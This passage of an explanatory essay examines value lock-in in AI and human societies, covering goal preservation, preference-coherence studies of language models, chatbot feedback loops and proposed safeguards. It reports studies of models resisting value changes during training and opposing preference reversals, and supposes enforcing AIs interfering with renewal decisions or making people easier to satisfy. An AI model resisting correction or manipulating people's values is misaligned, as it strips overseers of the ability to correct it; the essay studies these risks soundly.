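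This protection depends on the copies' errors being independent. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance between checks that a single event, such as a faulty update or a hack that exploits a flaw in their shared software, damages all the copies in the same way. The majority would then fail about once in 1,000 checks, whether there are five copies or nine. Comparing the copies wouldn't reveal the damage, since they would all match.

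Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is fair to assume that copies fail independently when the cause is a small hardware fault, but not when it is a larger event. They recommend storing copies far apart so that an earthquake or a fire can't destroy them all. Distance doesn't protect against a flaw in software that every site uses. They describe cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about threats to a dominant institution, because centralised power might make a worldwide attack possible. An institution could run different software at each site, but it would then have to ensure that all the systems interpreted its values the same way.

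### An intact text still needs interpretation

An institution could preserve every word of its constitution and still lose what the founders meant. Suppose the constitution guarantees each person one vote, and a woman later makes a thousand digital copies of her mind. Comparing stored copies of the constitution would confirm its wording but not settle whether she now has one vote or a thousand and one.

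Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that an institution store an AI that holds its original values, as well as a written statement of them. The institution would restart the AI whenever a hard case arose, and the AI's values would not have drifted while it was stored. But the AI would first have to learn how the world had changed, and its ruling might depend on who briefed it. The institution could start several copies, tell them the facts in different orders and let them debate. If the order alone changed their answers, the institution would know something was wrong.

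An institution could also ask a less-informed copy of a mind to check a more-informed one. But an earlier version can't always tell whether a later one has been corrupted or has learned something. A judge preserved from 1790 might well have reported votes for women as drift. A strict institution would reverse that change, so the checking procedure would block moral progress even while working as designed.

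If the judges kept disagreeing, the institution could choose a safe compromise and avoid the subject from then on. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that it could even ban the kinds of philosophy that cause trouble, or stop technological progress so that new cases never arose. These measures would keep a society stable partly by stopping it from learning. Even incoherent values could survive, because nobody would examine them closely enough to find the contradiction. The researchers hope that few institutions would do this.

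### Can values be separated from other thinking?

Arguments for goal preservation usually rest on the assumption that an agent's utility function is separate from its knowledge, so it can learn any number of facts without changing what it wants. Human minds don't seem to work like this. *AGI and Lock-in* describes people's values as spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, so learning can change them. If AGI turns out to be similar, its values could drift through learning even if storage were perfect and every computer worked correctly.

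Even a clearly written goal can fail when an agent's understanding of the world changes. Miller and colleagues mention an AI whose goal is to get as many souls as possible into heaven, and which then concludes that heaven doesn't exist. It must abandon the goal or reinterpret it, and the original goal may not determine which it should do.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several ways for an institution to stay stable even if individual AIs drift. It could often reset them to a tested state, have other AIs supervise them, and put important decisions to a vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds. Voting helps against random drift because the systems are unlikely to all drift in the same way. It works badly if the same false argument convinces every voter, which is quite likely when they are all near-copies of one mind.

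Resetting an engineer who has spent ten years on a project would also erase the experience that makes the engineer useful. The institution would have to let some systems gain long experience and rely on less experienced ones to catch their mistakes. If it couldn't understand their reasoning, it might have to limit itself to simpler technology.

The three researchers are less sure about this part of their argument than about storage. They know of no credible objection to complete stability but admit that they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation lasting millions of years on Earth, since it could avoid drift by giving up progress. Leaving aside hostile aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

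### Hanson's doubts about permanent control

Hanson doubts that AI values would be easy to keep separate from everything else. Software can be copied forever, yet its behaviour often changes and it becomes harder to maintain. He also thinks the argument in MacAskill's book depends on one AI or organisation suddenly taking over the world, which he considers unlikely. Many immortal agents could compete indefinitely without any of them winning.

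The objection is weaker against MacAskill's 2025 essay, which describes how treaties between countries or secure control of separate star systems could fix values without a single winner. These routes still require AIs with stable goals, so Hanson's doubt about software applies to them too.

Hanson adds that no power could rule "forever", because it would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think aliens are the most likely cause of an eventual end to lock-in. But a billion years is far longer than humans have existed, so competition from aliens would do little to help people living under bad values before then.

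Hanson's more practical warning is about attempts to prevent lock-in. MacAskill argues in his book for a long period of reflection, during which some central authority would limit conflict and competition between values. Hanson thinks an authority powerful enough to do this could itself become the permanent ruler, so a society that took this approach would have to trust that authority.

### Would competition keep values changing?

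Competition between many AIs might prevent any one set of values from taking over. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for this possibility in a December 2025 talk (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), responding to the fear that intense competition would leave only agents devoted to survival and growth. He points to plankton, which compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean yet remain very diverse. When one species becomes common, others gain from specialising against it, which limits its success.

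Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs with the same technology competing for scarce resources, where being slightly less competitive than a neighbour means death. Each AI can gain an advantage by caring a little less about its original goal and a little more about attracting allies. If the AIs can't agree to limit these changes, the survivors give up almost everything they first cared about and may end up with nearly identical utility functions.

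Miller and colleagues also describe how diversity could survive. Suppose AIs meet in pairs and can be aggressive or passive. When an aggressive AI meets a passive one, the aggressive AI gets 4 points and the passive one gets 0. Two passive AIs get 2 points each, while two aggressive ones lose 2 each. The rarer type scores higher on average, and the two types do equally well when each makes up half the population, so neither eliminates the other.

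Moral change can stop even when a population holds a stable mixture of values. The population could remain half aggressive and half passive for millions of years, and no third kind of value could take hold. Hanson also recognises that competition can end with the fittest values becoming the most common. Values could then become fixed without a dictator or a constitution, because anyone who departed from them would be outcompeted.

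Millidge is more hopeful about what competition would select for. He thinks that kindness, fairness and anger at cheats evolved because groups that cooperate do better than isolated individuals, so AI societies might develop something similar. This would require AIs of roughly equal power that gain from trade, remember one another's behaviour and can punish cheating. He admits that some of these conditions might fail, since AIs could merge instead of cooperating, or become able to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them. Cooperation among AIs also wouldn't necessarily include people, who might have little to offer in return.

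If neither a ruler nor competition fixes a society's values, they could keep drifting, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that this would last. They argue that a society with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the society has a 63% chance of entering one within 1,000 years and more than a 99.99% chance within 10,000. But this doesn't show that the society would stay there. If it also had a 0.1% chance of leaving each year, it would spend about half its time outside such a state, and its values would go on changing.

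## What evidence is there that values harden?

There is good evidence that many attitudes settle by early adulthood. The evidence that AI systems' own values have hardened, or that these systems are hardening people's values, is much weaker. Researchers have not observed values becoming permanent. They have found some evidence against hardening, including adults who change their minds for good, institutions that don't last, and AI models whose preferences shift easily with further training.

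### Do adults change their minds?

People often change their answers between surveys, but most of those changes don't last. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey. Between 2006 and 2014, this survey followed three groups of American adults, interviewing each group three times over four years.

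Kiley and Vaisey compared two accounts of why answers change. If people actively update their views, someone who gives a new answer will usually keep it, so the second answer predicts the third and the first adds nothing. If people have settled dispositions, their answers vary around a fixed baseline, so the first and second answers predict the third equally well. The two researchers fitted this equation to each measure:

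third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The parameter φ is 0.5 when people's dispositions are settled and near 1 when changes last. Most estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 measures showed no evidence of lasting change.

For example, 2,259 people were asked in three surveys whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first two surveys, 257 of them changed their answer, and 147 of those kept the new answer in the third. If every change had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, would have kept the new answer, because either answer was equally likely to be their usual one. Kiley and Vaisey therefore count the difference, about 18 people, as lasting changes, which is under 1% of the sample. This is probably too low, because the 129 assumes that all 257 changes were temporary. If 37 people had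 changed for good and the other 220 had split evenly, 147 would also have kept the new answer, so 1.6% is a better estimate.

Kiley and Vaisey found that, on most measures, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change, and the share never exceeded 5%. People over 30 showed no lasting change in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. But age made a consistent difference on only 22 measures, and older people changed more on eight of those, including whether ageing parents should live with their children.

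Small changes can add up over a lifetime. If a different 1% of adults permanently changed their view every two years, 20% would have changed after 40 years. At 2%, the total would be 40%. The method also makes views look more settled than they are, because mistakes in answering look like temporary changes, and it can't detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction.

Longer studies may give different results. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, points to growing evidence that attitudes change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much they change.

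### How opinion changes across generations

If adults rarely change their minds, a society's values change mainly when young people replace old ones. Kiley and Vaisey cite a 2016 analysis by Vaisey and Omar Lizardo, which found that this process best explained cultural change across a range of survey questions. Support for legalising marijuana seems to have grown this way.

All six questions on gay rights, by contrast, showed lasting change within individuals, during years when Barack Obama, other leading Democrats and some Republican leaders came out in favour of gay marriage. Attitudes to interracial marriage also changed a great deal. In 1972 over 40% of American adults supported a law against it, and three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that most attitudes remain stable because most issues never get enough public attention to change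 people's minds. If so, an attitude that has been stable for years may still be open to change.

### What would longer lives do?

Longer lives would slow generational change. Suppose 30% of today's adults support a reform, 80% of each new generation does, and nobody changes their mind. If people spend 60 years as adults and the population stays the same size, supporters become a majority after 24 years. If adult life lasts 600 years, this takes 240 years, and if nobody dies or is born, supporters never become a majority.

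Even a little persuasion changes this result. If 0.5% of opponents changed sides each year and no supporters did, the reform would have a majority in about 67 years even if nobody died. In reality, some supporters would also change sides, so this estimate is optimistic, but it shows that immortality alone needn't stop a society's opinions from changing.

Nobody knows whether a person of 300 would be as settled in their values as a person of 50. People may settle because of their age, or because their work, friends and family stop changing. If circumstances are the main cause, someone who starts a new career and family every century might keep changing their mind.

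### How long do constitutions last?

Constitutions are meant to make some of a society's rules and values harder to change, but most don't last long. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* puts their average lifespan at 17 years across all countries since 1789. The median is nine years according to the publisher's summary of Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), but nineteen according to another summary of the book.

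A few constitutions last much longer. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had lasted 100 years. If every constitution had a 1-in-17 chance of ending each year, only about two would have lasted that long, even if all 900 had been enacted at least a century earlier. Either some constitutions are much sturdier than others, or the risk falls as they age, as it does for a regime at MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", but we can't tell which from these totals.

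A constitution can last a long time without hardening. Ginsburg and Melton attribute much of the Norwegian constitution's 200-year survival to how easy it is to amend. A country may also replace its constitution but keep most of the old rules. A constitution's lifespan is therefore a rough guide to how long a society keeps its values.

Longer human lives might not make much difference to how long constitutions last. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identifies wars, other crises and ambitious leaders as threats to constitutions, and none of these depends on the founders dying. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions should expire often because the dead should not rule the living. Founders who lived for centuries could keep defending their constitution, but a long-lived president would also have more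 time to overthrow it.

### Do AI models have consistent preferences?

An AI model can harden its values only if it has some. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the choices of 23 language models fitted a utility function. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is:

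P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ turns the difference into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time.

This formula predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. Larger models' preferences also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples contained a cycle. Larger models' preferences were also more similar to each other, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to training on much of the same text.

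One weakness of the method is that models sometimes choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and count a repeated "A" as indifference between the outcomes. They found that this made the formula fit better, but a model with no stable view of the two outcomes could also answer "A" both times.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) proposes a different test of coherence. It takes outcomes from Mazeika's list and adds weaker and stronger versions of each to make a "ladder" of seven outcomes. For example, a model that values falling poverty should prefer a 20% fall to a 10% fall. A second AI model checks whether each step up a ladder is a clear improvement, so that an ambiguous question can't explain a model's failure to prefer the higher step.

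Other studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on how coherent models' preferences are. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence in what models chose in practice. It also reports that Huang and colleagues found that different models stated nearly identical values but often didn't act in line with them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026) found that no single utility function could reproduce models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. This is weaker evidence about models' own values, because the models were judging someone else's.

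### Do those preferences affect what models do?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the preference measurements on seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held out for testing, so the basic finding replicated.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it preferred. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version offered an outcome the model had ranked high, and another offered one it had ranked low. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which. The researchers also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work.

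| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the entry |
|---|---|
| Offered a highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Urged the model to do its best | 76.8% |
| Called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Tied success to a harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The models could evidently improve their work, but they didn't do so for the prospect of an outcome they preferred. Their choices between outcomes may therefore be consistent opinions but not goals that they work toward. The harmful causes did lower the quality of their work, so a description of the consequences can affect a model's work when those consequences are bad enough. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test what a model would do to stop someone from changing its values.

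### Do AI models resist having their values changed?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether values harden by asking models about futures in which their preferences had reversed. For example, a model that prefers falling poverty to a kayak would consider a future in which it preferred the kayak. The researchers compared how much the model disliked each reversal with how strongly it held the original preference. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences.

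The theory of goal preservation predicts this pattern, but there is a simpler explanation. Most people would also think it bad for an AI to start valuing a kayak above a fall in poverty, and a model could share that opinion without any drive to protect itself. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values, but Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), whom Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that some models act to preserve their values during training.

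A model's stated preferences can still be easy to change. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played six Americans for each question. Two passes through about 10,200 training questions raised the small model's agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. This is direct evidence against hardening, at least in a small model's answers to this kind of question. The researchers didn't test whether the new preferences would survive later training, or whether a much larger model would be harder to change.

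*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) proposes several tests of whether models harden as they improve:

- More capable models, with a better understanding of their situation, should be harder to steer.
- This resistance should begin suddenly instead of growing smoothly.
- Beyond some point, reversing a trained preference should do more and more damage to the model's other abilities.

Each prediction could fail. The first, for example, would be wrong if the most capable models were as easy to steer as weaker ones. Mazeika's finding about preference reversals fits this prediction only loosely, because it measures what models say about being changed, not how hard they are to change.

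### Could people and AI harden each other's beliefs?

Values might also harden through a loop between people and AI, even if neither would resist change alone. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a chatbot learns beliefs from its users and repeats them back. The users take its answer as independent support and become more confident, and the chatbot then learns from that confidence.

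In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements of it and reports a belief to the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs and sends back the result. Let N be the number of users plus the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each user, and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the true number if

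(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.2, each round trip multiplies the recycled evidence by 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so it soon outweighs any new measurements. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer that depends on its early errors. If both kinds of trust are 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25, so the recycled evidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth.

Whether having millions of users makes the threshold easy for a chatbot to cross depends on how the AI weighs them. If it gives each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), so that adding users doesn't make it more confident, the left side is λ₂, and lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows. They also note that fact-checking, and sources of AI ability that don't depend on users, could pull the group back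 towards the truth. Moral disagreements are harder to fit into the model, because they may have no true number to measure.

Their simulations used opinions instead of numbers. A small language model played both 100 people with different views on a topic from a Reddit debating forum and an authority that summarised those views. The simulated people repeatedly consulted the authority and revised their opinions. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one extreme. On whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9, on a scale where 0 and 1 were the extreme positions. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the simulations show how lock-in might happen but don't measure how likely it is.

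### What real conversations show

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and older versions of ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts users mentioned and arranged them in a tree of related ideas. They scored diversity from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

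Diversity on these subjects fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. The rise counts against the hypothesis, and the researchers suggest that users may have been learning to explore more with the chatbot.

They also looked for a sudden change in the trend each time the site switched to a new model version. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. The third result was fragile, since four of the six measures showed no statistically significant fall and one of those four tended upward. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were significant.

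Even a clear fall in diversity would be hard to interpret. A new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways, so it could change what people discuss without learning from their earlier conversations. The measure also records which concepts people mention, not which side they take. A user who argues for abortion and one who argues against it may look similar, while one who also asks about tax will look more varied. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops happened.

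### Does AI narrow what people think and write?

In 2025, Wenger and Kenett found that AI models' responses were much more alike than people's, according to *AI Revealed Preferences*. The paper also describes work from the same year by Jiang and colleagues, who found that models often repeat themselves and give answers similar to one another's. Jiang and colleagues blame training methods that penalise diversity and reward answers most people would accept.

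Models' values may be just as narrow. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares leading models with human survey profiles, using a standard list of values such as power, tradition and concern for others. Most of the models are close to a single profile that lies outside the natural human range. The paper suggests that training amplifies whichever values people describe most favourably.

None of this shows that users become more alike. Qiu and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which people's opinions did become less diverse, including work by Sharma and colleagues on search tools that use language models. But Qiu and colleagues also warn that most of the evidence comes from laboratories. Years of research on social media recommendation systems have produced conflicting results about echo chambers, which is another reason for caution.

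A better test would randomly assign people to different chatbots and follow them for years. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some users but not others. Researchers could vary whether the chatbot learns from its users, which would separate the feedback loop from the ordinary influence of its answers. To distinguish hardening from a temporary loss of variety, they could then give people good evidence against their views, or take the chatbot away, and see whether opinions spread out again.

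## What would a safeguard have to do?

A safeguard against wireheading and value-hardening would have to detect a change in values while people could still undo it, and judge the change by standards it hadn't already altered. The safeguard would also have to allow lasting commitments, stay open to correction and withstand groups that reject it. Several proposals meet some of these requirements, but none meets them all, partly because the requirements conflict.

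### Six requirements

1. A safeguard must notice the change. Contented wireheads don't complain, and citizens whose rulers designed their opinions approve of their rulers. Values can also settle so slowly that no single day looks important.
2. It must act before the change is irreversible. A regime at "lock-in escape velocity" may be past stopping before it has the technology for permanent control, and some self-modifications remove the wish to undo them.
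3. It must rely on judgement that the change has not already altered. Otherwise any change that produces approval will pass.
4. It must leave room for deliberate commitments. People marry, take vows and sign treaties because they want to bind their future selves. MacAskill points out in an essay for Forethought that two countries could both gain from a treaty enforced by AI, because it would spare them the costs of war and economic conflict.
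5. It must remain open to revision itself, since the people who write it could be as wrong as the judge from 1790 who thought votes for women were a corruption of the constitution.
6. It must survive competition from those who reject it. A cautious community achieves little if a reckless one outgrows or conquers it.

Acting early means judging a change before anyone has much experience of it. If people can easily revise a safeguard, they can also easily dismantle it, but a safeguard strong enough to defeat every rival may be impossible to correct.

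### When people approve of a change only afterwards

Independent judgement is the hardest of these to get, because a person may oppose a change beforehand and endorse it afterwards. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what someone values. Becoming a parent is a common example. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) how he struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew he would lose time with his friends, which he valued, but also that he might come to care more about time with the child.

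If a change causes people to approve of it, their later approval is poor evidence that the change was good. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised this problem in 2019 for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. As Pettigrew explains, one test of a nudge relies on the judgement of the person nudged, so a nudge that transforms someone can pass merely because it changed their values.

Even sincere and lasting approval may not justify a choice. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a woman has a virus that would give any child she conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around 40. The risk disappears if she waits three months. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has so much that she wouldn't swap it for any other. She should still wait, because she would value a child conceived later just as highly, and she now strongly prefers to have a child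 without the risk.

Regret is no more reliable. Another of Pettigrew's characters could write a novel that meets her present standards, but writing it would raise her standards and make her wish she hadn't bothered. She would also regret not writing it.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman is considering a permanent treatment that would replace her ambition with contentment. She values her present life at 50 and life after treatment at 10. Once treated, she would value her new life at 100 and her old one at 5. If she refuses, her values would stay as they are.

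| Rule | Value of treatment | Value of refusing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present self decides | 10 | 50 | Refuse |
| Her treated self decides | 100 | 5 | Accept |
| Present and later selves count equally | 55 | 50 | Accept |
| Later self gets 20% of the weight | 28 | 50 | Refuse |
| Present and treated selves must agree | 10 and 100 | 50 and 5 | Refuse |

If we let the woman's later self judge her decision, she will approve of whatever she chose. Her treated self would be glad she accepted, but her untreated self would also be glad she refused, since she would still value her old life at 50 and the treated one at 10.

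Pettigrew defends choosing by a weighted average. Each past, present and future self scores the life that would actually result from a choice, and the person picks the choice with the highest α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + …, where each U is one self's score and the weights α add up to 1. In the example, the person picks treatment if the later self's weight w satisfies 10(1 − w) + 100w > 50, so w must be above about 44%.

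Pettigrew suggests that the weights should depend partly on how closely connected the selves are, through shared memories, beliefs and values, and partly on whether one has benefited from another's sacrifices. A treatment that greatly changed the woman's values would reduce her later self's weight, so the rule discourages drastic changes. But it could allow a series of small ones. If she considered each treatment separately, each new self would be closely connected to the one before and would get a large weight, although the woman at the start would have refused the final result.

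The number of selves matters too. If she counted every year equally, with one year before treatment and 40 after it, treatment would average almost 98, and her present objection would hardly count.

The score of 100 may also mean less than it appears to. Pettigrew compares combining different selves' scores to averaging temperatures, which makes no sense if some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. If the treatment merely made the woman score everything ten times higher, her 100 would equal 10 on her old scale.

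Another of Pettigrew's examples shows a risk in applying the average to an AI's decisions. A diner can choose between two pills. The first would make her love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and she would then eat the sorbet. The second would make her hate both, chocolate slightly less, and she would then eat the chocolate. She would prefer chocolate after either pill, but she should choose the first pill and the sorbet, because she will love what she eats. This is sensible for a diner, but an AI that maximised the same average for a whole population would have the incentive Carroll and colleagues identified to make people easier to satisfy. Only the weight on people's earlier selves would restrain it.

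Letting only people's earlier selves decide whether their values change would harden those values, though earlier selves do support some changes. For example, Pettigrew describes a man who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it a little less. He could learn to by spending more time with a witty friend.

The source of a change may also matter. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that values can change because of outside forces or from within, and that philosophers have hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy. A user whose chatbot gradually makes her less ambitious may never have made a choice like the serious man's decision to spend time with his friend.

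### Who could judge independently?

People who have been through a change know what it is like, but it has altered their judgement, and people whose judgement is still independent may not understand the change. Pettigrew discusses Paul's objection that people sometimes can't know how much they will value an outcome, which would leave them unable to calculate an average.

The problem is worse for societies. If rulers design the next generation to approve of them, that generation's approval is not evidence that the rulers chose well. Giving more weight to future views that are closer to present values may be reasonable for someone choosing a career, but it is a bad guide to moral progress. Slaveholders would have given very little weight to descendants who opposed slavery, and those descendants were right.

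### Waiting periods and reversible trials

A safeguard could combine a waiting period with a reversible trial. A person would have to request a treatment, wait some months and request it again before receiving it temporarily. After returning to their old values, they might be the best judge of the change. No one writer is closely associated with this idea, but consumer law already has a simple version of it, which gives buyers time to cancel a purchase.

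A trial could help the woman in the worked example. Suppose the treatment wears off, she remembers it clearly, and she values the treated life at 60 instead of 10. She has probably learned something about that life that she couldn't have known before. If she still values it at 10, her score of 100 came mainly from the treatment.

The main objection is that the treated woman would have a strong reason to prevent the reversal. Returning to her old life would mean falling from 100 to 5 by her altered values. The treatment would therefore have to wear off without her consent, which might feel to her like a serious assault. Her memories could also mislead her afterwards if the trial had left her with a craving like that of Portenoy's patient.

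Waiting periods still allow binding commitments. Pettigrew describes a man who could irrevocably promise 10% of his pension to charity, although he expects to prefer giving the money to his children once he retires. A rule could let him make that promise if he asked twice, several years apart. But waiting periods only apply to changes people request, so they can't help someone whose values shift through years of flattery. They would also be hard to maintain if a neighbouring country offered permanent treatment the same day.

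### Limits on designing successors

If moral progress depends on newcomers who are free to disagree, as MacAskill suggests, a safeguard would have to protect that freedom. It could let parents and AI developers encourage honesty and concern for others but forbid them to build in loyalty to a party or immunity to argument. Inspectors could test whether a new AI system ever revises its positions when given good arguments against its developer's views.

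No way of training an AI is neutral, because the developer has to give it some values. MacAskill told Wiblin that AI should have "prosocial drives" and perhaps a broad, uncontroversial idea of good outcomes. But what counts as uncontroversial changes over time, and the developer may benefit from defining it a certain way. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill predicts that AI companies will train their systems not to argue for their own rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. If most future beings are digital, as he expects, whoever chooses their opinions will shape most of the opinions in the world.

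Competition can also undermine a limit on design. A community whose children are free to leave its faith will shrink relative to one that designs its children to stay, unless the open community attracts enough converts.

### Rules that expire

MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period unless people reauthorise them. Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

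MacAskill suggests measuring the duration of AI-enforced rules in either calendar time or computation. If AI systems think 100 times as fast as people, a 20-year law lasts the equivalent of 2,000 years for them. But if the world's computation grew tenfold each year, a law that expired after 20 times this year's total would last just over two years, which might be too short for people to debate its replacement.

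The enforcing AI would need to treat the expiry date as part of its goal. An AI that valued only what the law achieved would have the usual reason to preserve its goal, and might interfere with the renewal decision.

The main objection to expiry is that the people who decide whether to renew a rule have lived under it, and it may have shaped their opinions. Expiry also endangers good rules. If a ban on torture lapses every 20 years, people who want to torture can prepare for the year it lapses. An amendment clause avoids this by keeping a rule in force until people change it. Expiry seems better suited to questions that nobody yet understands. MacAskill's examples include what rights to give AI systems and how to use resources in space.

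### AI that stays uncertain about values

Technical fixes for reward tampering could stop an AI from corrupting its reward signal, but they wouldn't help it work out whether its goal was good. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI might need to be unsure what is good and motivated to do whatever really is good, instead of pursuing fixed aims. MacAskill thinks this is easier for designers to get right, because an AI with a slightly wrong method for investigating values may discover its mistake, whereas one with slightly wrong values will probably protect them. AI of this kind could also give people better advice, much as a president is better served by advisers of good character than by cronies.

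MacAskill doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want models that make predictable moral judgements, stick to the status quo and avoid controversy. Uncertainty about values can also conflict with corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it. An AI that came to believe its owners were badly wrong about animals might no longer think it should obey them. MacAskill still thinks developers should pursue corrigibility too, because it lowers the risk of an AI takeover and gives them time to get the rest right.

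An uncertain AI may not stay uncertain. Suppose it gives a moral view even odds, then hears seven arguments, each three times as likely to come up if the view is true than if it is false. If it treats the arguments as independent, it becomes more than 99.9% sure. If all seven came from one persuasive source, its confidence is unjustified, but it may have as much reason to defend its values as an AI that was certain from the start.

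### Acting on what people would want

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. This would avoid locking in anyone's present opinions, including the designers'.

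The main objection is that the result depends on how the AI extrapolates. The AI must decide which imagined changes count as learning and which as corruption, so it still faces the before-and-after problem. It might predict that the woman in the worked example would welcome contentment once she had experienced it and count this as knowing more, and nobody could easily check the prediction.

People's extrapolated wishes might also never agree. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say it isn't impossible that all institutions that took philosophy seriously would end up behaving in similar ways, for instance if there are moral facts for them to discover. The starting point and the method might matter less if that happened, but otherwise whoever chose the method would also choose much of the future.

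### The long reflection and viatopia

Toby Ord and MacAskill have promoted a "long reflection", in which people would first make the world safe from catastrophe and then take as long as they needed to debate what a good future would be. People would do the thinking themselves instead of having an AI predict what they would conclude. Meanwhile, they would postpone large irreversible decisions, such as who owns distant star systems.

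The main objection, which Hanson raises in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, is that this would require a central power that might never give up control. MacAskill is also wary of concentrated power, and told Wiblin that a single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflecting, because rulers hear too little disagreement and the people who reach the top are often terrible. He would rather spread power among several countries, but then each may fear that the others will race ahead while it reflects. He thinks governments could sustain a slowdown if spying made cheating easy to detect, since each could respond to what the others did.

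MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible version of viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where to go. A viatopia might have abundant wealth, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to examine their values and arrange debates so that better arguments tend to win.

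MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at one ideal society, and with fixing urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance on which problems to choose. But viatopia is more a goal than a mechanism. MacAskill gives only a provisional list of its features and says little about how to achieve them. People who disagree about the destination may also disagree about whether society is on course. For example, a convinced hedonist could object to a century of debate about wireheading because people would miss out on bliss in the meantime.

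### What has to stay firm?

*What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein's review of MacAskill's 2022 book, highlights the book's central metaphor of values as molten glass that people should keep fluid. A safeguard for that fluidity must itself be hard to change, because a rule against locking in everyone else's values is useless if those who want to break it can repeal it.

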